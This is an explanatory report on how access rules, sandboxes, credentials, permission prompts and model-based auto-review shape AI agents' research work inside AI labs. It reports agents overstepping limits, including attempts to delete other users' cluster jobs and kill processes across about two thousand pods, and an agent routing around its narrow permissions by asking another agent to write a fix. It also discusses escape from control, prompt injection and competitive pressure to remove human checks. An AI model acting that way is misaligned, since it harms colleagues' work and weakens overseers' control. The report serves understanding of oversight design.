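# Institutional and access barriers to AI agents working inside AI labs

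## What an AI agent needs in order to do research inside a lab

The companies that build the most advanced AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also use those models to build the next ones, mostly through AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal, a code repository or a job scheduler. Agents now write most of the code at the leading labs. How much they add to research depends partly on what the model can do and partly on what the company lets it access. An agent that could repair a failing training run is of no use if it cannot read the run's logs, or if it must wait over a weekend for someone to approve the repair.

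A limit on what an agent can contribute is a barrier if the same model would do the work once access, rules or workflow changed. It is an ability limit if the agent still fails with all the access, tools and information a human colleague would have. A company can decide to remove a barrier, but overcoming an ability limit usually requires a better model.

AI agents doing research inside a lab work under what researchers call internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. Used more loosely, the term also covers a company's own work with a model it has already released. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports from a July 2025 workshop that lab researchers often start working with new models before the public gets them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report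 (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks of agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

A few years earlier, the question of access hardly came up. Code-completion tools suggested the next lines in a programmer's editor, and chatbots had only what someone pasted in. The employee copied in an error message, copied out the answer, ran it, and came back with the next error. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* traces how the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, moved from code completion to agents that work alone for half an hour at a time. Such an agent typically runs under the account of the employee who starts it. According to *How Anthropic contains Claude's expanding access across its products*, FeedBagel's summary of an Anthropic post, the company once found it unthinkable to give its model Claude enough access to take down internal services, but within about a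 year such access was routine. In November 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reported that agents at the lab control part of its computing budget and run experiments for the next Gemini model. The lab has not said how much of the budget they control.

### One experiment from idea to merged change

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) and then into more than sixty tasks. A small experiment involves all six phases. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model learns mathematics faster if training begins with easier problems, and wants to test this on a small model.

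Research in a lab starts with reading its code, most of which may be in a single very large repository, or monorepo. A human researcher opens it with a company account and knows which of two similar data loaders the current training runs use, probably because a colleague once mentioned it. An agent needs permission to read the repository and a record of the colleague's remark that it can find. Anthropic's infrastructure team writes notes for the agent and stores them beside the code. In company material that Toner and colleagues quote, new data scientists have Claude Code read the team's entire codebase, pick out the relevant notes and explain which sources feed which dashboards.

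Next the researcher changes the loader so that problems arrive in order of difficulty, and runs a quick test on a machine with the right libraries. An agent that is allowed to read code but not run it can't test the change, so a mistake that a ten-second test would catch goes unnoticed until the real run.

The experiment also needs data, in this case math problems with difficulty labels. Getting permission to use data may be easier than working out which dataset is the right one. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a platform with 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users, one of whom complained of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ. Some tables include logged-out users and some do not, and the column names do not always show which. The complaint concerns analytics tables, but training sets are probably not much tidier.

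An agent also needs AI chips. A lab runs its training and experiments on a research cluster, a shared pool of chips that it allocates through quotas and queues. An employee has a share and can ask another team to lend idle machines, while an agent either draws on its user's share or has none. In Anthropic's guide to long scientific jobs on a cluster, the agent saves its work to the repository after every meaningful unit, partly because the compute allocation might run out mid-session, and a person can log in to the cluster to redirect the agent.

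Launching the run takes credentials, the keys and accounts that let a person or program use a system. An expensive run may also need somebody's approval. If the job crashes on startup, a human researcher can ask the infrastructure team, and several teams at OpenAI held office hours for this purpose. An agent cannot attend office hours, so it needs to get the same knowledge from documentation, code or logs. Agents seem to be doing so. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents have become good at troubleshooting internal infrastructure, that attendance at the office hours has fallen, and that one team has stopped holding them.

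Someone must now watch the training run, catch problems as they emerge and correct them. A researcher can check a chart on a phone in the evening and remember what a healthy one looks like. An agent needs measurements it can query, a session that outlasts the working day, and the authority to stop and restart the job. Access may matter more here than at most other steps because agents are already better at this work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents passed 79% of training-run checks but, according to OpenAI figures, failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

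When the run ends, the researcher compares the result with a baseline. It helps to know that last month's baseline had a bug, or that a colleague tried something similar in spring, gave up and never wrote it down. An agent with full access to the results database still lacks both facts. The researcher then posts the finding in a channel and defends it in a meeting. An agent needs permission to post and someone to read what it posts. Finally, the researcher submits the change to the shared code as a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect before it is merged. If the lab requires a human reviewer, an agent's change has to wait until that person gets to it.

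Toner and colleagues assign most of these steps (writing code, monitoring, fixing bugs, assembling data) to research engineers, and assign choosing hypotheses and allocating compute to research scientists. This split affects access because the engineering steps mainly require accounts and machines, which a company can easily provide, while allocating compute requires authority over resources that other people want.

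### Five kinds of barrier

Before any agent can start, someone has to decide where it runs, which files and tools it can reach, which actions need approval, how people observe the work, and how results return to the company's records. OpenAI lists these decisions in its developer documentation for software that hosts Codex. People still have to make them however capable the model is. The obstacles in the experiment above fall into five kinds: computing access, code and data access, security policy, tool integration, and workflows built around people.

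An agent needs computing access, which depends on money and chips. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine-learning tasks. It gives an agent twelve hours on a machine without AI chips and a budget of $10, $50 or $200 for training compute and data. Stronger agents reliably produced better models when they had more to spend. Since only the budget changed, the smaller budget was a barrier for those agents. It hardly matters for an agent that cannot spend the extra money well. A budget that did not limit a lab's agents last year can therefore become a barrier when the lab adopts a stronger model.

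For code and data access, the clearest example is the data agent that Xu and colleagues built, which inherits the permissions of whoever is asking. If an employee is not allowed to open a table, the agent cannot open it either, so it flags the gap or uses other data that the employee is allowed to see. This means the agent cannot combine what two teams know unless its user already has access to both.

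Security policy can stop an agent from doing work even when it has the necessary skill and machines. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI required its Astra model to run in higher-security research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The rule reduced what researchers could do with Astra without changing the model's abilities. It is a barrier in the sense that it limits the work, but OpenAI had a serious reason for it, and many barriers are worth keeping.

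Tool integration concerns whether an agent can operate the tools it is allowed to use. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI built an internal software product of about a million lines without writing any of them by hand. The engineers connected Codex to a browser's debugging tools, so that it could operate the application and see the screen, and let it query logs and performance measurements. Codex could then reproduce bugs by itself and work on instructions such as getting startup under 800 milliseconds. More tools do not always help, because overlap that people can tolerate when choosing tools by hand can confuse an agent. Xu and colleagues first gave their data agent the full set of tools, found that those with overlapping functions confused it, and got more reliable results after reducing the set.

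The last kind, workflows built around people, covers steps that assume a human pace or presence. As Codex produced more code, Lopopolo's team found that human review had become the bottleneck. The team moved almost all review to other agents and made human review optional, and the agents now often merge their own changes. Lopopolo adds that so few checks before merging would be irresponsible where output is low, and that the results depend on how the team structured that repository. Mistakes also do less harm in a product that engineers can patch the next morning than in training code, where an unnoticed bug can waste weeks of computing.

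The kinds of barrier overlap. A rule that a person must approve every launch is a security policy if the lab wants a check on the agent, and an inherited workflow if it dates from when only people launched anything. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies keep "AI permission lists", which would record the level of human review that applies when an AI system changes production code, starts a training run, deploys a model or opens sensitive data. They also warn that these lists may differ from practice, because staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without looking, in which case the review requirement does little to restrict the agent.

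### Applying the test

The cleanest way to apply the test is to hold the model fixed and change its surroundings. Xu and colleagues did this on a small scale by asking their data agent the same question about daily users of an image tool twice, with and without its memory of earlier corrections. The agent was still working after 22 minutes without the memory, but worked for only 1 minute 22 seconds with it, since the memory pointed it to the right tables. This is one pair of screenshots that the builders chose, so the size of the gap means little, but the comparison is the right kind.

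Some failures reflect limits in agents' ability rather than their access. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments, but their best result gave only 15% of the human technique's improvement. A bigger budget might have helped somewhat, but the agents fell well short even with the most obvious barrier, lack of compute, removed.

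Published measures do not always separate what a model can do from what a lab allows it to do. Epoch AI rates each research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 4, the AI completes most of the task while a person supervises and approves. If a lab requires a person to approve every training run, that task cannot score above 4, however good the model gets. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) includes a comparison from OpenAI, which presents its own staff's heavy use of Codex as an example of what happens when cost, access, training and buy-in mostly stop being obstacles. But those staff also work at the company that makes Codex, which may itself affect how much they use it.

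It can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model's poor judgment or from missing information. Suppose a team agrees in a chat thread that every part of a program must fetch data through one shared interface, but nobody records the decision in the repository. Weeks later, an agent writes code that bypasses the interface, and a reviewer rejects it as poor judgment. Lopopolo attributes such failures to missing information. Lopopolo's team made slow progress at first, which Lopopolo blames on an "underspecified" environment rather than on Codex, because the agent knew no more about the thread than an employee who joined three months later. The team began recording such decisions in the repository, with an index of about 100 lines that directs the agent to longer documents and automatic checks that keep those documents current. If the same model uses the interface once the decision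 is recorded, the missing record was a barrier. It belongs under code and data access if the thread existed but the agent could not search it, and under workflows built around people if the decision was never written down.

A new employee who is missing information can also ask the team for it. If an agent can ask but guesses instead and fails, the failure is an ability limit, because the agent had everything a colleague would have had. Written guidance can also be too generous. Enough of it removes almost any failure, because at some point it contains the solution. Guidance should stop at what a human colleague would know, which includes the decision about the interface but not a line-by-line plan for the code.

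Lopopolo's evidence falls a little short of this standard because it includes no reported trial of one fixed model before and after the notes were added. The team started with GPT-5 in August 2025, and by January 2026 OpenAI was running its data agent on GPT-5.2, so the model behind Codex probably improved while the engineers were improving its environment.

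## Why one slow step can hold back a fast agent

The benefit of removing a barrier depends on how fast the agent does everything else. Suppose an experiment takes 100 hours from idea to merged change. An agent can speed up the coding, debugging and analysis, which take 80 of those hours. The other 20 are waiting time, while someone grants access or approves a step, and a better model does not shorten them. If the agent does its work twice as fast, the 80 hours become 40 and the experiment takes 60. If it works ten times as fast, the 80 hours become 8, but the experiment still takes 28.

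Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help a computer little when part of a program has to run in sequence. The usual formula is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the speedup of the whole process, p is the share of the original time that the agent can speed up, and s is how many times faster the agent does that share. In the example p is 0.8, so at s = 10 the whole experiment runs about 3.6 times faster (1/(0.2 + 0.08)). S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 5 in this example, however large s becomes.

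Now suppose the lab halves the wait, from 20 hours to 10.

| Agent's speed on its share (s) | Hours per experiment | Hours with the wait halved | Gain from halving the wait | Extra experiments per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 1.20 times | 3.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 1.33 times | 8.3 |
| 10 | 28 | 18 | 1.56 times | 19.8 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 10 | 2.00 times | 50 |

Halving the wait always saves ten hours, which is a sixth of the cycle when the agent's speed, s, is 2 and more than a third when s is 10. At s = 4, either doubling the agent's speed or halving the wait cuts the cycle from 40 hours to 30. The lab gains more from a better model when s is below 4 and more from a shorter wait when s is above 4.

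The wait is fixed in the formula, but faster agents can make it longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as staff pushed more code through the company. If reviewers can check 40 changes a week, waits are short when agents submit 30, but when agents submit 60 the backlog grows by 20 every week. Scientists outside AI labs have a similar problem. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey by Google and MIT researchers in which scientists reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

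A researcher with several agents can avoid some of the waiting by starting a second experiment while the first is held up. This works well when an approval takes the approver two minutes but comes only after a weekend. It doesn't work when the design of the second experiment depends on the first one's result, or when the approver has no time to spare, because the second experiment then joins the same queue.

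### When a better model should get less access

Approvals and access limits slow agents down, but labs have reason to keep some of them because they also prevent damage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, argues that an agent with more permissions is more likely to escape human control, and that its escape would be more severe. Such an agent can run more and larger experiments and start more sub-agents without asking anyone. If its goals differ from the company's, it could also influence how the lab trains and tests the next model.

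A stronger model can do more harm with the same permissions, for instance by finding a security flaw in the cluster that a weaker one would miss. It also makes fewer careless mistakes, such as deleting the wrong directory. As models improve, the expected loss from accidents may therefore fall while that from deliberate misbehavior rises, so the total could increase or decrease.

The decision can be written as a comparison at the margin. Let *a* be how much access agents have and *m* how capable the model is. G(a, m) is the lab's gain, and L(a, m) is its expected loss, meaning the probability of each kind of incident multiplied by its cost. The lab should widen access as long as a little more of it adds more to G than to L, and stop where the two are equal:

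∂G/∂a = ∂L/∂a

A better model changes both the marginal gain and the marginal loss from giving an agent more access. A rational lab widens access further if the gain rises more at the current level of access, and tightens it if the loss rises more, even though the agent is now more useful.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose each extra experiment is worth $10,000 to the lab, and dropping one approval halves the wait. Per 1,000 hours, dropping it is worth about $33,000 with a slower agent (s = 2) and $198,000 with a faster one (s = 10). With the slower agent, dropping it also adds a 0.1% chance of a $10 million incident, an expected loss of $10,000, so the lab drops the approval. With the faster agent, it adds a 0.5% chance of a $100 million incident, an expected loss of $500,000. The lab should then bring the approval back, because the expected loss has grown fiftyfold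 while the gain has grown only sixfold. OpenAI's August 2026 restrictions on Astra at least fit this pattern, since they followed new evidence about what the model might be able to do.

If better monitoring stops nine in ten of those incidents, the expected loss falls to $50,000 and the lab can again drop the approval. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to have something like this in mind. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he concludes that confidence in monitoring will increasingly determine how fast AI progresses, more than capability will.

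Labs may make this comparison badly for two reasons. First, the probabilities are very hard to estimate. With the faster agent, the answer depends on whether the chance of a $100 million incident is above or below about 0.2%, and no lab has enough experience of such incidents to know. Second, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, companies take the risks but the public may suffer the consequences. If $80 million of the $100 million loss falls on other people, the lab's own expected loss is only $100,000. It would then drop the approval to gain $198,000, even though the total expected loss is $500,000.

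### The case that competition removes human steps quickly

Pistillo and colleagues expect labs to hand AI research over to agents completely, and soon. Once agents do most of the work, the steps that people still hold limit its speed, and removing each one gives a larger speedup than removing the one before. In the worked example, suppose the 20 hours of waiting consist of two ten-hour approvals and the agent works at ten times human speed. Dropping the first approval cuts the cycle from 28 hours to 18, making it 1.56 times faster. Dropping the second cuts it from 18 to 8, making it 2.25 times faster. Dropping the last approval therefore gives the largest speedup, even if that approval matters most for safety.

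Competition adds to the pressure. Labs expect that once models help build their successors, an early lead could compound into a lasting one, so a delay of a few weeks might set a lab back by much more than that. A lab also can't easily see how much its rivals let their agents do, and may overestimate how many checks they have dropped.

Pistillo and colleagues offer some strong evidence for this view. They cite Anthropic's figures that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Their calculation that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do is weaker evidence than it looks. Agents produce tens of millions of transcripts a week at Anthropic alone, and no company ever had people reading all of them, so a low review rate does not show that a human step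 has disappeared.

Labs say they have handed over decision-making less than any other part of the work. People still set broad research directions and decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. This is what we would expect from the marginal comparison, because these decisions take up few hours and a wrong one can cause large losses. A lab that cared about its own losses would hand them over only if competition made the gain much larger. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to do this, and cite company expectations that point to 2027 or 2028.

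The argument also mostly treats a human step as a delay, although a good review can save time. If a ten-hour approval catches a mistake in one experiment out of five, and each mistake would take 60 hours to fix, dropping the approval saves 10 hours per experiment but adds an average of 12 hours of repairs. Faster agents can redo code more quickly, but a failed training run uses the same amount of chip time whether a person or an agent launched it. Competition would therefore probably lead labs to remove checks on small, reversible tasks first, and checks on large runs much later.

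### The case that organizations change slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. Their claim is about society at large. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. A lab doesn't need a regulator's permission to change how it reviews code, so the argument needs some adapting before it applies to labs.

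In a September 2026 comment on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan argued that AI can take over any work people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that people will keep the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to write down. Many software companies, for example, now have AI write nearly all their code, but they ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. Narayanan therefore expects no sudden jump as the share of research tasks that AI leads approaches 100%.

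Safety is another reason to expect delay, apart from inertia. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in areas such as prediction tools for hospitals, adoption lags decades behind invention, largely because of safety. Labs keep some of their checks for the same reason. Narayanan welcomes the remaining human bottleneck as a way to stay in control, and Pistillo and colleagues also want people to keep authority over the most consequential decisions. They disagree mainly about whether competition will lead labs to remove those human steps.

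The best-known historical support for slow change comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David asked why electric power took so long to raise productivity in American factories. Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive, and the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved some fuel but didn't change the layout. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings. Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory to make these changes.

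Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson generalized this in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A major new technology requires investments that statistics mostly miss, such as new procedures and training. While firms make these investments, they use measured labor but produce little measured output from it, so productivity looks worse than it is. Later, the unmeasured investments pay off and productivity growth looks better than it is. The error follows a J-shaped curve over time.

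### How well the factory comparison fits a lab

A lab that adopts its own agents avoids several of the problems that factory owners had. Much of what it needs to rebuild is code, documents and permission settings, which agents can help rewrite, and it doesn't have to tear down a building. The people who know the model best work at the same company as its users, and can change the model or the workflow when the two don't fit. David's four decades also cover a whole country's industry, including the owners who converted last. One determined owner could electrify a factory much sooner, and there are only a handful of leading labs.

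The J-curve seems to fit better. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI spent its early months building tools and writing down decisions so that Codex could use them, an investment that output figures miss. Anyone who measured the team's output then would have concluded that agents added little. Labs also have to adapt to faster change than factories did. Electric motors changed fairly slowly, but labs replace their models every few months, so a workflow that a team designs around one model's weaknesses may be out of date by the time everyone has learned it.

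Recent figures from Anthropic are evidence against a very long delay. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as over the previous twelve months. METR attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI, though the public version of its report leaves out the reasons. If that is right, a lab can reorganize enough to get large gains within about a year. The remaining human steps may take longer to change, since a lab presumably changes the easiest ones first.

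### Scarce chips

Even a lab with no access barriers would still have to wait for its experiments to run. In the worked example, suppose 30 of the 80 hours counted as work the agent could speed up are actually time on AI chips, which a faster agent does not shorten. With no waiting for people and an infinitely fast agent, the experiment would still take 30 hours, so the speedup cannot exceed 3.3 times.

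In practice a lab has some choice. It can run a smaller experiment, stop a bad one early or think longer about which to run, and in this way use research labor to make up for missing chips. Economists describe such trade-offs with a formula that combines labor, L, and compute, C, each measured relative to its starting level. With equal weights it is

progress = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with p = 1/2, and extra labor soon stops helping. At ρ = 0, a limit known as the Cobb-Douglas form, progress is √L × √C, and extra labor always helps, though less and less. The table shows the speedup when labor grows and compute does not.

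| ρ | 10 times the labor | 900 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 30 | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the middle value and gets a ceiling of about 30 times the current pace. The figure of 900 comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times faster. The researchers guessed that progress would speed up by between 2 and 20 times. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already backed up waiting for compute. They expected small experiments to speed up most, because coding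 is much of the work, but some techniques work only at large scale and can't be discovered through small experiments.

These are five people's guesses from March 2024, and they are consistent with anything from Amdahl's law to a ρ somewhat above −0.2. Better evidence is hard to find. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the data behind it shaky, and says automated researchers might find ways around the bottleneck. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes one such way: better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need in the past, so a fixed stock of chips could support more and more of them.

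The choice of formula matters less for modest speedups. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a Cobb-Douglas formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a lab would need about 3.5 times the labor to double progress with the same chips. In July, METR (2026) guessed that AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers by the same factor to double the company's overall research progress. Cotra's estimate is higher, at four to nine times, partly because Cotra counts better algorithms as only one source of more capable models, alongside larger training runs.

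The same exponents reduce the value of removing a barrier. Halving the wait for the faster agent lets a lab do 1.56 times as much work, but if its chips stay the same, progress is only 1.56^0.55, or about 1.28, times as fast. Such a lab has a strong reason to buy more chips for research, which makes the effect of agents hard to measure. Tadepalli argues that AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half once the growth in Anthropic's research compute is counted.

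Scarce chips also affect which barriers are worth removing. If an approval takes five hours but the chips for the run won't be free for eight, removing the approval won't start the run any sooner. But if the chips sit idle until someone approves the run, the approval wastes five hours of what may be the lab's scarcest resource.

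## How labs give agents access to code, data and computers

An agent can launch an experiment on idle chips only if it works under an account with permission to use them. The account also determines which code and data the agent can read, and how much damage an attacker could do by taking over the agent. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *Zero risk isn't the job* that an agent at the company either works with an employee's credentials or has a service account, which the company sets up for a single job and which belongs to no person.

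### Employee credentials or a separate account

Letting an agent use an employee's credentials is the quick way to give it access. The agent can immediately do whatever its user can do, and the user is responsible for the result. The data agent that Xu and colleagues built at OpenAI works this way, and Codex largely does too. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that employees must sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, so its usual controls and logs cover whatever Codex does for them.

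An agent that runs with a researcher's permissions may get far more access than it needs. A researcher who has spent three years at a lab might have permission to use forty internal systems. If the researcher asks an agent to fix a plotting script, the agent needs one or two of them, but anyone who hijacks it can try all forty.

Someone has to work out what access a service account needs for a job, then expand its access whenever the job changes. This is easy for an agent that does the same thing every day, but research changes direction more often. If an unexpected result makes another team's logs relevant, an agent with employee credentials may be able to open them immediately, while an agent with a narrow service account has to wait for an administrator to grant access.

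Clinton's main example is an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers respond to security incidents. It had permission only to read production logs, post in Slack, and draft a document about the incident afterwards. The worst outcome the security team could come up with was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted channel. In November 2025 the company replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident after the change, the agent found the cause before any engineer arrived. It had no permission to change code, but it used Slack to ask another agent that did, and that agent wrote a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

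A better model thus did more with the same permissions. Anthropic kept the new arrangement, and agents there now routinely ask each other for help in chat channels. An agent with a narrow account can therefore do more than its own permissions allow, if other agents will help it. Human review of code changes was the safeguard that mattered here, and it applied whichever agent had written them.

Clinton is more wary of letting an agent use a person's identity in systems the person isn't watching, because it then becomes unclear who is accountable. An overnight research run under an employee's account seems to fit that description.

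### What an agent can reach from its sandbox

A sandbox lets a lab keep much of the convenience of employee credentials while limiting what an agent can do with them. In May 2026, OpenAI's administrators limited Codex to two modes, and users could not override this. In one mode, Codex could only read files, and in the other it could also edit files in chosen folders, such as an engineer's own code directory. Some everyday commands, including those that list pull requests, could run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI could block dangerous commands or require approval for them. These rules predate the restrictions that followed the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face.

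Anthropic places tighter limits on the coding agent that employees call on from shared workspaces such as Slack. This agent, which by July 2026 was writing more than half of the code in Anthropic's pull requests, works in temporary virtual machines (simulated computers) that have no access to the company's production keys and accounts. Clinton's principle is that an agent's environment should never hold a credential worth stealing. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, follows this principle by sending requests without a key to a relay outside the sandbox. The relay adds the key and forwards the request, so the agent can use a service without being able to log in to it.

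Both companies also limit which sites their agents can contact. OpenAI allows the destinations it expects, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. One reason for these limits is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. If a hijacked agent can contact only approved sites, it is much harder for the attacker to get stolen data out. The limits also slow research somewhat, because some of what researchers need is on unfamiliar sites, such as the code for a new paper or a dataset on a university server. An agent running overnight will make little progress if it has to wait for a person to approve each of these sites.

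### Submitting jobs and merging code

To start a job on a research cluster, an agent typically writes a short file specifying which program to run, on how many chips and for how long. It submits the file to a scheduler, which checks the account's quota and queues the job. A lab can let an agent view jobs without letting it change them. OpenAI's published sample rules let Codex inspect jobs and read their logs without approval on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. The sample contains no such exemption for starting or deleting a job, so those commands would presumably need approval. An agent with only these permissions could diagnose a crashed run but would have to ask before restarting it.

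Agents at Anthropic evidently can try to change jobs on its computing clusters, because the company has had to stop them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from an internal incident log, in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger case, in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. Claude had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. An automatic check caught the commands before they ran. By default, Anthropic's checks now block an agent from modifying shared jobs that it did not create, but it can still manage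 its own.

Labs, and teams within a lab, differ in who merges an agent's code. At Anthropic, Clinton writes, a person reviews the coding agent's work before any of it is merged. At OpenAI, Codex was already reviewing every internal pull request in December 2025, according to OpenAI's summary of a talk, though a person may have reviewed many of them too. Human review is optional on Lopopolo's product team at OpenAI, but that is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats training code.

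### From permission prompts to automatic approval

Until 2026, the usual way to control an agent at the edge of its sandbox was a permission prompt. The agent showed its user the command it proposed to run and waited for approval. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for a whole piece of work. This suggests that people do read an agent's proposals when the decision is worth their time, and that most individual commands aren't worth the time to review.

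Many users had also found ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts switched off, and that almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance. Some of those rules approved any Python program, which can do nearly anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had the same rule. The prompts therefore slowed down the people who kept them but did not control the agents of people who avoided them.

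Both companies responded by having a model answer the prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, an agent can read files and edit its own project freely, since a person can inspect and undo those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second model, which quickly decides whether to allow or block them, leaning toward blocking. If it decides to block an action, it reviews the action more carefully. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the review cut this to 0.4%. A blocked agent gets the reason and tries another way. The system prompts a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

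In OpenAI's version, auto-review, a model reviews actions that Codex wants to take outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, without needing approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied 7, and Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those 7, which left 3 that needed a person. This is a 240-fold reduction in interruptions, close to the roughly 200-fold reduction the company reports for its sessions overall. If a user takes five minutes on average to notice and answer a prompt, 720 prompts mean 60 hours of waiting, compared with 15 minutes for 3 prompts.

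According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer changes who approves Codex's actions but leaves the sandbox's network and file limits the same. Anthropic's auto mode tightens some limits by setting aside users' broadest advance approvals, such as a rule approving all Python programs. Someone who had relied on such a rule could find auto mode slightly slower.

Dropping an approval raised the expected loss in the worked example, but the trade-off between speed and safety looks different here. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The company was testing its own product, and people may be more careful with their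 own code than in a staged exercise. But the size of the gap suggests that a lab loses little safety by giving up a check that people have mostly stopped performing. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

The gain in output is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode merge about 25% more pull requests, but people who adopt a new mode early may already have been more productive. The change spread quickly inside both labs. By April 30, a week after OpenAI released auto-review to the public, most of its staff's use of the Codex desktop app went through it. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, and by August it was the default for all internal use of Claude Code. This barrier was probably among the easiest to remove, because the labs were replacing a nuisance with software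 they had built themselves.

### Rebuilding code and tools for agents

Automatic approval does little for an agent that cannot find its way around the code. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI began with one large instruction file, which took up space the agent needed for the task and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a short index that now also links to other records, including design documents, quality grades for each part of the product, and plans for complex work with a log of progress and decisions. An agent that takes over a half-finished job can read the plan instead of asking whoever started it.

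Each proposed change also gets its own running copy of the application, with separate logs and measurements, which the system deletes when the task ends. An agent can break its copy without disturbing anyone. Lopopolo reports that agents often work this way for six hours or more on a single task, frequently while the engineers are asleep. A lab could do something similar for research code, but it would need separate AI chips for each copy of a training run, whereas copying a web application costs almost nothing.

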